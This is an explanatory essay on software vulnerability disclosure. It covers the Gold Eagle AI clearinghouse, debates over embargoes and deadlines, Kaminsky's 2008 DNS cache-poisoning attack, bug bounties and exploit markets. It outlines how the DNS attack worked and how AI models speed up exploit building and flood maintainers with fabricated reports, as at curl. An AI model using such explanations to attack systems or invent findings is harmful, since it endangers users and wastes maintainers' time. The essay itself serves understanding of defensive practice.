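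The lapses seem to have done little immediate damage. About a month into the first one, a CISA official told reporters that sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). He had an interest in saying so and gave no figures in those remarks. But Michael Daniel, whose Cyber Threat Alliance shares such information among companies, also saw little change. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said the uncertainty may instead have discouraged organisations from starting to share, a loss that would be hard to count.

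A long renewal of the act has support in both parties. The House's defence bill would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will not agree unless the law also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His Democratic counterpart, Gary Peters, has accused him of confusing the act with the agency with the same initials. By late November 2026, neither chamber had secured an extension beyond 11 December.

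### Gold Eagle

AI models can now find so many software flaws that the people who handle reports struggle to keep up. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with volunteers from the AI industry and from operators of critical infrastructure. It would stop participants scanning the same software twice, find and confirm flaws, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches. The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in mid-July as Gold Eagle and said it was already taking reports.

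Reports come in through VINCE. An SEI spokesman told Cybersecurity Dive that software, including AI, would analyse and rank them before passing them to CERT/CC, whose staff could then begin coordinated disclosure. If Vera had found the Paperbarn flaw with an AI scanner, Gold Eagle might have discarded ten duplicates of her report and judged its urgency, but somebody would still have had to contact Marlow and wait for a patch. CISA calls Gold Eagle a supplement to existing channels. Lawyers at Wiley Rein note in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that CISA tells people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE.

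The government has published little else. At the launch Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, did not name the AI developers taking part, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. The launch statement included no budget and no count of flaws received or repaired. One participant has named itself in WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, a notice from the water industry's sharing centre.

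Companies also do not know how well the law protects them. A senior official said at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if the 2015 act expired, as The Record reported in *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) quotes a lawyer who warned that a bank reporting its own flaws could invite regulators or lawsuits even with the act in force.

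Critics ask why the government needed a new body. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the software firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws, and that the administration should restaff the agency. CISA had lost people to layoffs, resignations and transfers, including some transfers to immigration enforcement, according to Ropes & Gray's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. The criticism is hard to answer on intake, since CISA already received reports through VINCE. Coordinated scanning and automatic sorting at this scale would be newer, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, doubts that the scanning can work, because researchers outside the programme will keep scanning whatever they like.

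Moussouris thinks the sorting could be valuable if Gold Eagle does it well. But she also worries that CERT/CC has too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months, and that Treasury lacks the trust CERT/CC has built with researchers over decades. In her view, a single store of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to any foreign intelligence service that broke into it.

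Others doubt that faster sorting addresses the main delay. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that security teams already had more repairs than they could finish, and that coordination does not add engineers to do them. In the Paperbarn case, Gold Eagle might have shortened the 57 days before the patch, but it would not have made the town council install the patch. Moussouris wants the government to record a baseline now, because without one nobody will know whether Gold Eagle helped.

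## The 2008 DNS flaw and the argument over when to publish

Coordinated disclosure, which Vera chose for the Paperbarn flaw, became the usual practice only after finders and vendors had argued about it for years. In the early 1990s, a finder could report a flaw to the vendor or to CERT/CC and then wait. CERT/CC normally published nothing until a patch was ready, and the vendor could take as long as it liked. Vendors said secrecy kept attackers from learning about flaws. Secrecy also spared vendors embarrassment and made it easy for them to put off repairs, because customers didn't know about the flaws.

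### From Bugtraq to a draft standard

In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post the details of a flaw, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Rauch, 1999) defended such lists. Rauch was a founder of SecurityFocus, which ran Bugtraq. He argued that keeping a flaw quiet makes sense only if the honest finder is the first to find it, and that attackers had often held an exploit for months or years before the vendor heard of the flaw. He also thought that open discussion taught programmers to avoid old mistakes, and said that new buffer-overflow exploits had slowed from ten a week to a trickle. That claim was premature, because less than two years later the Code Red worm spread through a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server.

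Rauch conceded that publication gives dangerous code to careless people. But he pointed to a web-server flaw that few attackers had used, even though its exploit had become public while millions of machines were vulnerable. One case cannot settle the argument, and he admitted that nobody could know what would have happened if the finder had kept quiet. He also used "full disclosure" loosely, since many of the people he counted as its supporters told the vendor first.

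Vendors complained that people who found flaws never gave them a chance, or appealed to an unwritten notice period whose length nobody could state. A researcher who called himself rain forest puppy wrote one down. He announced it in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000) and issued a second version that October, after more than 400 suggestions. The *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* gives a vendor five working days to answer the finder, and then requires a progress report at least every five working days. A vendor that stays in contact can take as long as the repair reasonably needs. If the vendor goes silent, the finder may publish. The policy also advises against announcing a flaw without its details, because other people will then look for it and may find it.

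Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, attacked the practice of publishing exploit details after Code Red and four other worms had spread within a year. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) pointed out that each worm used a flaw for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions. Some had the same file names and exploit code as the published versions. He argued that administrators need a patch but do not need to know how the attack works, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

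The copied code is good evidence against publishing working exploits but weaker evidence for secrecy in general. Vendors had released patches for these flaws long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year earlier, and many computer owners had not installed the patches. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, replied in *Crypto-Gram* (2001) that Microsoft was leading an effort to restrict information, and that vendors had done little about private reports until researchers began to publish.

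A compromise came from Steve Christey of Mitre, a non-profit research company, and Chris Wysopal, one of the L0pht members who had testified to the Senate. Their draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (2002), gave duties to both sides. The vendor had to acknowledge a report within 7 days and try to repair the flaw within 30, or explain why it could not. The finder was to allow more time to a vendor acting in good faith, and to take disputes to a coordinator. After the patch, the vendor could ask the finder to withhold the details for up to 30 more days. Christey wrote in *it's all about timing* (2002) that much of the draft came from RFPolicy, which had dealt mainly with the researcher's side.

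They offered the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, and withdrew it within weeks. Fisher (2002) reported in *Security Proposal in Jeopardy* that the group's security leaders thought a code of conduct fell outside their work. Other critics found the definition of "responsible" too narrow and feared that vendors would use the text to discourage disclosure. The word itself implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible, however long the vendor had delayed. Microsoft replaced it with "coordinated" in 2010.

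### How Kaminsky's attack worked

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. Each internet provider runs a server that looks up names for its customers. When that server doesn't know an address, it queries the server responsible for the name and stores the answer, often for a day or more. A forger whose false answer arrives first can send all the provider's customers who look up that name to his own computer. To make this hard, the provider's server put one of 65,536 numbers on each query and ignored any answer with a different number. A forger who lost the race had to wait until the stored answer expired before he could try again, so taking over one name might take years.

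In January 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a security consultant in Seattle, found a way to start a new race immediately. He asked a server for a series of names that did not exist, such as 1.example.com and then 2.example.com. The server had no stored answer for any of them, so it had to send a new question each time. If one of his forged answers arrived before the real one, the server also accepted the false directions it contained for the rest of the domain, so he could take over example.com itself.

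Suppose an attacker can deliver 100 forged answers before the true one arrives. His chance of winning a race is then 100/65,536, or about 1 in 655, and after roughly 450 races he has probably won one. At 50 races a second, that takes nine seconds. *Secret Geek A-Team Hacks Back, Defends Worldwide Web* (Davis, 2008) reports that Kaminsky's demonstration took less than ten seconds.

The repair made the server send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of about 65,000 numbered channels on a computer. A forger then had to guess both the port and the original number, which together have about 4.3 billion combinations. The attack would take about a week, and an alert network operator would see the flood of traffic. The underlying weakness remained, and removing it would require a digital signature on every answer, which DNS engineers had been trying to introduce for years.

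### The joint patch and the leak

Kaminsky took the flaw to Paul Vixie, whose organisation distributed BIND, the most widely used DNS software. The weakness was in the design of DNS itself, as MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* explains, so nearly every vendor's software had it. If one vendor had patched first, attackers would have learned from its patch how to attack the other vendors' customers. On 31 March 2008 Vixie and Kaminsky brought the main DNS developers to Microsoft's campus near Seattle. Davis counts 16 people at the meeting, while a CNET article among the court papers in *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson et al* counts 16 vendors.

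They agreed to release their patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky would explain the flaw at the Black Hat conference on 6 August, so network operators would have about a month to install the patch before they learned what it was for. The port repair fit this plan because it made every kind of forgery harder, so it did not point directly to Kaminsky's method. But secrecy made testing difficult. Nominum, which supplied DNS service to broadband providers with 150 million customers, had to change its software without the usual trials outside the company.

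The patches came out on schedule. Kaminsky then asked other researchers not to speculate in public, and many of them objected. Bejtlich (2008) argued in *Speculation* that people who advise managers have to weigh the cost of an emergency change against a danger they can describe, so they cannot just say "trust Dan". Vixie asked him in reply whether he would have preferred the full details on the first day, when attackers could have used them before he had patched.

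Halvar Flake, a German researcher, supported everything Kaminsky had done except the request for silence. In *DNS Speculation* (2008), he wrote that asking people not to speculate gave nobody more time and hid the real danger from the public. On 21 July he posted his own guess at the flaw, which was close. Thomas Ptacek's security company, Matasano, then published a full description. Kaminsky had explained the flaw to Ptacek and two others on 9 July, hoping to win over his critics. Ptacek apologised and said the post had gone up in error, according to CircleID, but others had copied it before he took it down. CircleID's *Day 30* puts the leak 13 days into a planned 30-day silence. About a week later an intruder used the method on an AT&T server in Texas, and sent some customers trying to reach Google to a copy of the site that clicked on advertisements.

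Both sides could find support in the case. As far as anyone knows, competing vendors in several countries kept the secret for the 99 days between the meeting and the patch, and supporters of coordination have cited the case ever since. Those who favoured publication could reply that once the patches were out, a capable outsider needed less than two weeks to work out the flaw, as RFPolicy had predicted. Metzger (2008), in *Kaminsky finds DNS exploit*, accepted both points. He was not surprised by the leak but was glad of the extra weeks.

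There is some evidence of how much patching happened in those weeks. Kaminsky ran a web page where people could test whether their provider's server was vulnerable. He reported that 86 percent of the tests in the first few days found a vulnerable server, compared with 52 percent about two weeks later. Visitors to the page probably patch sooner than other people, so the true improvement may have been smaller.

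### How deadlines became normal

The date of Kaminsky's talk had served as the vendors' deadline. A finder without a famous flaw or a scheduled conference talk needs another way to tell a careful vendor from a slow one. A fixed deadline is a crude way to do this. CERT/CC adopted one on 9 October 2000, according to disclose.io's *a sourced history of the terms*. By default, it would publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch.

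Google made 90 days the best-known deadline for fixing a flaw before it is published. In 2014 it formed Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, including those of Google's competitors. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that Google cared more about catching it out than about protecting customers. Google replied, in effect, that making exceptions for powerful vendors would defeat the purpose of a deadline, but a month later it added a 14-day extension for vendors about to release a patch.

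Since 2021, Project Zero has given vendors that repair a flaw within the 90 days another 30 before it publishes the details, so that users have time to install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90. In July 2025 the team began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. The trial is meant to help companies that build other people's code into their products and often learn of a repair long after its release.

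Vendors seem to have taken the deadline seriously, judging by Google's own figures. In 2021 they took an average of 52 days to fix flaws that Project Zero reported, compared with about 80 days three years earlier, and only one flaw remained unfixed after both the deadline and the extension. Vendors may have become faster for other reasons too, and few finders have Google's power to embarrass them. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* calls 45 to 90 days the normal range for disclosure.

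Two international standards cover the vendor's side of disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, requires a vendor to give outside finders a way to report flaws, acknowledge their reports, and publish notices that users can act on. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers the vendor's internal work, including confirming the flaw, judging its urgency, and building, testing and releasing the repair. Neither sets a deadline for the repair, so a vendor could follow both and still take a year.

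### What a deadline costs and saves

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) worked out when a deadline helps. In their model, the vendor chooses the day τ on which it releases a patch. A quicker patch costs more to make, so the cost C(τ) falls as τ rises. Customers lose L(τ, T) to attackers, where T is the day on which a planner such as CERT/CC publishes the flaw. The vendor bears only a fraction λ of that loss, so it minimises C(τ) + λL(τ, T). The planner cannot order the vendor to hurry, so it can only choose T to try to minimise the total cost, C(τ) + L(τ, T).

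Invented figures for Marlow illustrate the result. A patch costs $3.6 million divided by the number of days Marlow takes to produce it, so a patch that takes 60 days costs $60,000. Attacks cost customers $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret, because a few intruders may have found it, and $8,000 a day once it is public. Marlow bears a quarter of these losses through refunds. For simplicity, every customer installs the patch on the day it appears.

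| Deadline | Day of the patch | Cost of the patch | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| 60 days | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| 30 days | 42 | $85,000 | $129,000 | $214,000 |

Without a deadline Marlow takes 120 days, twice as long as would be best for everyone, because its customers bear most of the loss from delay. With a 60-day deadline it finishes on day 60, because one more day would save about $1,000 in programmers' time but cost $2,000 in refunds. A 30-day deadline is worse than none, because Marlow hurries but still finishes 12 days late, and attackers have the details for those 12 days. Finders have to choose a deadline without knowing any of these figures, which is one reason to use a standard period and allow extensions.

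Arora and his colleagues also found that more time does not always produce a better patch. If some customers can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a feature, the planner should publish sooner. But publishing sooner can raise the total cost, because it puts customers who cannot protect themselves in more danger.

Vendors release patches sooner when a flaw is made public. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) examined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. They found that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1 percent chance of finishing on any given day, its average wait of 100 days would fall to about 40. Faster patching does not show that customers are safer, because attackers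 also move faster. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) had already found that attacks jumped when a vendor patched a flaw that had been secret until then.

### Whether finding flaws helps at all

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla questioned both camps' assumption that finding flaws does good. He argued that finding a flaw helps only if attackers would otherwise have found it, or if it noticeably reduces the number left. If a program has thousands of flaws and two people rarely find the same one, a report may cause attacks that would never have happened, because the patch reveals the flaw to attackers. Rescorla looked at discovery dates for four operating systems and found no clear evidence that any of them was running out of flaws.

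Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers keep unusually good records. In *Milk or Wine* (2006) they traced each flaw reported over seven and a half years back to the version in which it first appeared, so that flaws in new code would not hide a decline in flaws reported in old code. Reports of flaws in the oldest code became less frequent, which suggests that finding and repairing them was leaving fewer to find. But half of those flaws had survived for at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD's developers also care about security far more than most, so Rescorla could still be right about ordinary software.

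His argument depends heavily on how often two people find the same flaw. Ablon's RAND study used a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits to estimate that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of such flaws in a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) counted duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, and estimated that 15 to 20 percent are found by someone else within a year.

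The studies measured different things. RAND's exploits came from a group that looked for flaws others were likely to miss, and the study could not count outsiders who found one of these flaws and kept it secret. Herr and his colleagues studied popular open-source programs, which many people search for flaws at once, often for rewards.

If the chance of rediscovery is constant through the year, the chance that someone else finds a flaw within 90 days is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(90/365), where *r* is the yearly rate. This is 1.4 percent for a yearly rate of 5.7 percent and 5.4 percent for a yearly rate of 20 percent. At either rate, a 90-day embargo usually ends before anyone else finds the flaw. But the chance may not be constant. Herr and his colleagues found that 20 percent of Android flaws had a second finder within 90 days, and only slightly more did within 120. People often find the same flaw at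 about the same time, perhaps because a new tool or a recent discovery led them to the same code.

### AI and the case against waiting

AI models are such a tool, and anyone can use them. Himanshu Anand, an analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, thinks they have made the 90-day deadline obsolete. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* summarises his argument that the deadline was based on four assumptions. Whoever found a flaw was probably the only one who had, anyone else would be slow to find it, the vendor had a head start, and attackers would need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit.

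In April 2026 Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing, and learned that ten people had reported it in the previous six weeks. He also used a language model to build an exploit in 30 minutes from a published patch for React, a popular tool for building websites. He chose these cases to make a point. The shop's flaw was easy to exploit, and the React exploit could only make a test site stop working. Neither case gives a rate to compare with the 2017 estimates.

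His third case was an embargo that failed. At the end of April Hyunwoo Kim reported two flaws, which he called Dirty Frag, to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Together the flaws let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. On 7 May he agreed a five-day embargo with the distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users. Within hours an outsider published details of one of the flaws. Kim then released everything, although no distribution had a patch ready, and Microsoft saw attacks within 24 hours. AI may have helped the outsider, but Kim had already submitted his fixes publicly. A week earlier another team had published Copy Fail, a similar Linux flaw that it had found with about an hour of AI scanning. The kernel already had a fix, so no embargo was broken, but attackers were using the flaw within days.

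People who maintain open-source software were having the same argument on a public mailing list, in the thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Jeremy Stanley, who handles flaw reports for the cloud software OpenStack, started it in late April. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find whatever an AI model had found, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws. Clemens Lang of Red Hat had some evidence for this, as separate groups using AI were reporting the same flaws to his company during the embargoes. Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer, wrote that "embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. He now releases fixes at once and leaves unnecessary details out of the descriptions. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle listed others who seemed to agree, including the kernel's maintainers and the developers of BIND,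 the program that Vixie had patched in secret in 2008.

### The case for keeping deadlines

Greg Dahlman answered Stanley that it matters how hard a flaw was to find. A flaw that a small free model can find on a desktop computer is practically public, but one that cost an AI company tens of thousands of dollars in computing time is not. AI has also made flaws easier to find without making them equally easy to repair, so ending an embargo gives a maintainer another emergency and no extra help. Tarreau thought that a determined person could find such a flaw anyway by running a small model several times. The two disagree about a fact, and nobody has published the figures that would settle it. Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse that sorts out duplicate reports, could publish how many duplicates it receives and how far apart they arrive.

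Even a high rate of rediscovery would not justify publishing a flaw before a patch exists. If AI raised the chance that someone else would find the same flaw within a year to 90 percent, the chance during the 57 days that Marlow needed would be about 30 percent, assuming a steady rate. Clustered discoveries could raise that chance, but if Vera had published the flaw on day 903, every attacker would have known about it at once.

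Some finders also report flaws only because they expect discretion. A sender from ROI AI, a company that had reported about a dozen flaws to OpenStack, objected when OpenStack's maintainers made a serious one public. He said that he would not have reported it if he had known they would do so, and that Stanley had not called any of his reports duplicates. He has a business to promote, but if a finder stops reporting, the maintainers are left with a flaw they do not know about.

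A disclosure policy can set a deadline and still allow earlier publication. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) covers flaws the company finds with its own AI models. Anthropic normally publishes after 90 days or when a patch appears, whichever comes first, and aims for 7 days if attackers are already using a critical flaw. If a maintainer does not answer within 30 days, Anthropic brings in a coordinator.

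| Policy | Time before publication | Details held back after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy (2000) | Open, while the vendor keeps in touch | None |
| CERT/CC (2000) | 45 days | None |
| Christey and Wysopal (2002) | 30 days, with extensions | Up to 30 days |
| Project Zero (2021) | 90 days, with a 14-day extension | 30 days |
| Anthropic (2026) | 90 days, with a 14-day extension | 45 days |

The newest part of Anthropic's policy concerns the volume of reports. A person checks each report before it goes out, and the company tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. This protects volunteers from getting too many at once. But while a flaw waits to be reported, its disclosure deadline hasn't started, and its maintainer can't fix it. The 45-day delay is also less useful than it once was if attackers can build an exploit from the patch in half an hour.

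Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for two kinds of waiting. Project Zero's 90 days give a vendor time to write a patch, and patches are still necessary in 2026. Tarreau objects to holding back a finished patch so that many parties can release it on the same day. The mailing lists that Linux distributions use for this allow a delay of at most 14 days, but waiting even that long has become riskier. After reading the replies, Stanley came to roughly Tarreau's position and told his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary.

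Releasing a repair early and quietly can also leave users exposed. Yves-Alexis Perez of Debian, a large Linux distribution, replied to Tarreau that his team cannot read every change to every program and misses security repairs when nobody points them out. Greg KH, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, expects the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act to help, because he reads it as requiring open-source projects, from December 2027, to report the security flaws they fix. That reading is generous, because the act's Article 14, which applies to manufacturers from 11 September 2026, requires reports of flaws that attackers are already using. Debian may still have to find repairs for other flaws itself.

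## Netscape's 1995 bounty and the two markets for software flaws

For most of the 1990s, someone who reported a flaw privately could expect at best a line of thanks in the vendor's notice. Netscape, which made the most popular web browser of the time, was the first well-known software company to offer money. It made the offer about three weeks after two Berkeley graduate students, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, showed how to guess the keys that its browser used to encrypt private data.

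On 10 October 1995 Netscape announced a "Bugs Bounty" for the test version of Navigator 2.0. A spokeswoman told the Associated Press, in *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*, that the company wanted to harness "the intelligence of all the people out there on the Internet". Netscape offered $1,000 for a severe security flaw and an item from its shop for a lesser one. People who found other serious bugs entered a draw for 50 mugs and 50 polo shirts. Netscape paid only the first person to report a flaw, and only if its engineers could reproduce it. The company alone decided which flaws were severe.

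The bounty's rules survive in *Bugs Bounty??* (1995), a mocking post to a mailing list. Its anonymous writer calculated that the 50 mugs cost about as much as one Netscape share, and asked why a company that wanted reports would not promise to answer questions about them. People who hunt for flaws still complain that vendors judge reports about their own products and reply slowly.

### How paying became ordinary

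A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of vulnerabilities. Few vendors copied Netscape's at first, although Mozilla, which took over its browser code, began paying $500 a flaw in 2004. Security companies also bought reports of flaws in other companies' software. iDefense started in 2002, and TippingPoint opened its Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) in 2005. Each reported the flaws to the vendor and used the knowledge to protect its own customers before a patch came out, so those customers in effect paid for the reports. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) reports that in 2006 ZDI bought 82 flaws and Microsoft patched at least 17 that came from iDefense or ZDI.

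Google began paying for flaws in its Chrome browser in January 2010 and in its websites that November. Microsoft did not start paying for flaws until 2013. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, both founded in 2012, made bounties practical for smaller companies by running the website, handling the payments and, for an extra fee, checking the reports.

In April 2016 the US Defense Department used HackerOne to run Hack the Pentagon, a 24-day trial bounty on five of its public websites. More than 1,400 people registered, about 250 sent at least one report, and the department accepted 138 flaws as valid. The trial cost about $150,000, or roughly $1,100 a flaw, and half of the total went to rewards. Defense Secretary Ash Carter said that hiring a firm for the same work would have cost more than $1 million. Nobody tested that estimate, but the department has run bounties ever since.

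### What happens to a report

Suppose Marlow had offered a bounty on Paperbarn before Vera found her flaw. She would first read the scope, which lists what she may test. It covers the newest version of Paperbarn on her own machine but excludes customers' servers, so she would install a trial copy and try her request on that. Her submission would give the version, the exact request, the file it returned and what an intruder could do with it.

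The next step is triage, in which someone at Marlow, or at the platform it has hired, repeats her steps and judges how serious the flaw is. Wang, Banchio and colleagues describe Google's triage process in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). Google's engineers rate each report and pass any real problems to the teams that own the products. Most reports reveal no real problem, though one good report can reveal several.

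Marlow then checks for duplicate reports. A student who reports the same flaw four days after Vera usually gets nothing, even if he worked just as hard. He cannot see her report, so he has to take Marlow's word that it exists.

Marlow's published table might offer up to $5,000 for a flaw that exposes private files. Google treats such figures as maximums, and its reviewers adjust them for the quality of the report and for anything that makes the attack harder. The last step is disclosure, which some programmes allow once the patch is out and others allow only with the vendor's permission.

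### What the rewards buy

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of bounties at Chrome and Firefox. (Wagner was one of the two students who had embarrassed Netscape.)

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Cost over three years | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties paid | 501 | 190 |
| Share of patched flaws in security notices | 28% | 24% |
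| Cost per day | $485 | $658 |

The daily costs come from SecurityWeek's report on the study, which compared them with about $500 a day for one engineer. On a narrower count of Chrome's flaws, outsiders had earned 371 bounties, while the most productive employee had found 263 flaws. So Google got more from outsiders than from its best employee, for about what an ordinary engineer would cost. But Firefox's total is exactly 190 payments of $3,000, so it excludes the wages of the people who checked the reports, including the worthless ones.

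Outsiders are also useful because they tend to find different kinds of flaws than employees do. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found this by comparing reports on the same two browsers. The flaws attackers used also differed from those outsiders reported, which suggests that vendors could gain by paying more for the kinds attackers prefer.

Most hunters earn little from bounties. Finifter and his colleagues found that the typical recipient had earned a single reward and that hunting did not usually pay as well as a job. Google paid 632 people about $10 million in 2023, an average of nearly $16,000, but a few large rewards pull an average like that well above what most people get.

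Economists disagree about whether higher rewards bring in more reports of flaws. Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne's records to estimate that a 10 percent rise in rewards brings only 1 or 2 percent more valid reports, because bug hunters also work for reputation, practice and fun. Wang and her colleagues studied Google's July 2024 increase of up to 200 percent in its top rewards, and found that high-value reports increased. Both experienced hunters and talented newcomers responded.

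Both results could be right. HackerOne's clients are mostly smaller companies with less serious flaws, and Google's increase was largest for the rare flaws that take months to find. Google was also the only large programme to raise its rewards at the time, so it may have drawn hunters away from other companies. In that case the same increase would achieve less if everyone copied it. The opening of a separate bounty for Google's cloud services that October could also explain part of the rise. Most of the study's authors work at Google.

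### Replacing staff and buying silence

A company can treat a bounty as a cheap substitute for staff who prevent or fix flaws. Katie Moussouris, who helped set up the Pentagon's trial, has warned companies against paying for new reports when they can't handle the ones they already get. She also argues that very large rewards could tempt employees to quit and sell what they know, or to tip off a friend outside the company. The browser figures suggest that a bounty is not enough by itself, since about three-quarters of the patched flaws came from other sources.

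A bounty can also pay for silence. Telang and Hydari, whom Wang and her colleagues cite, criticise programmes that keep reports hidden, because the secrecy lets vendors delay patches. The worst known case was at Uber, where two intruders copied the details of 57 million riders and drivers in 2016 and demanded money. Although the data had already been stolen, Uber paid them $100,000 as a bounty through its HackerOne programme and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken none. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation.

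### How machine-written reports ended curl's bounty

Curl is a free program that moves data across networks, with billions of copies in use in phones, cars and servers. Daniel Stenberg leads the small group that maintains it. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) recounts that the project began paying bounties through HackerOne in April 2019 and eventually paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15 percent in the earlier years to less than 5 percent in 2025.

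Many of the bad reports came from people who had asked an AI model to find a flaw and pasted in its answer. Such a report may name real functions and describe a convincing attack that doesn't work. Suppose writing a report costs $1 and one in 1,000 wins a $2,000 reward. Someone who sends 1,000 reports makes a profit of $1,000. If each report takes an hour to check and an engineer's hour costs $80, the project spends $80,000 on checking to learn of one flaw. Before AI models, a sender had to work for hours to write a plausible report, which kept most people from trying.

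Stenberg told etn.se, in *cURL removes bug bounties*, that the project had to slow the flow of bug reports "in order not to drown". The project ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted by TechRadar in *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), it blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

The curl project still wanted reports. It was back on HackerOne in February, without rewards, according to CoClaw (2026), an anonymous website. Stenberg did not object to AI itself. He knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026). Anthropic later offered open-source projects access to its newest model through the Linux Foundation, so maintainers could search their own code for flaws without waiting for outside reports.

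Mozilla kept paying but asked for more proof. Under its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), a report earns nothing unless it includes a simple test case that reproduces the flaw. An engineer can run such a test in minutes, so the rule shifts much of the work back to the sender. It works better for browser flaws, where a test file can make the program crash, than for flaws that depend on how several systems fit together.

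### Selling a flaw to a government

Someone who finds a flaw and wants more than a bounty can sell it to a buyer who does not want it fixed. Charlie Miller, who had spent five years at the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote a 2007 paper describing his two attempts to sell flaws. In 2005 he found a flaw in a common Linux program that let attackers break in remotely. The NSA took almost nine months to clear it for release. A friend with government contacts then looked for a buyer in exchange for 10 percent of the sale price.

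One agency offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he thought he had asked too little. The deal required the exploit to work against a particular version of Linux. He handed it over, and the buyer spent more than two weeks testing it. During that time he had not been paid and was no longer the only one who had the exploit. He was worried, so he posted a hash of it, a short string computed from the file, to a public mailing list. The hash did not reveal the exploit but would let him prove later that he had it on that date. He eventually settled for $50,000.

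His second attempt at a sale, on behalf of an acquaintance who had found a flaw in PowerPoint, failed. He had agreed on a price of $12,000 with a security company when he learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw, 24 days after its discovery.

These sales show why brokers exist. A buyer cannot judge a flaw without seeing it, and once he has seen it he no longer needs to pay. The seller cannot prove that he has not sold the flaw to anyone else, and it can become worthless overnight if someone else patches it. A broker with a reputation to protect can test the exploit, hold the money, find customers and pay in instalments that stop if the flaw becomes public.

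### What brokers and vendors offer

Miller found prices ranging from Mozilla's $500 to the $250,000 that an official said some buyers paid. In 2007 iDefense offered $16,000 to $24,000 for flaws in common server programs. Several brokers have since published their prices. The table compares their offers for one of the most valuable products, a set of exploits that takes over an iPhone without its owner doing anything.

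| Buyer | Year | Highest basic offer | What happens to the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 2025 | $2 million | Apple repairs it |
| Zerodium | 2019 | $2 million | Government customers use it |
| Crowdfense | 2024 | $7 million | Government customers use it |
| Operation Zero | 2023 | $20 million | Russian and other non-NATO customers use it |

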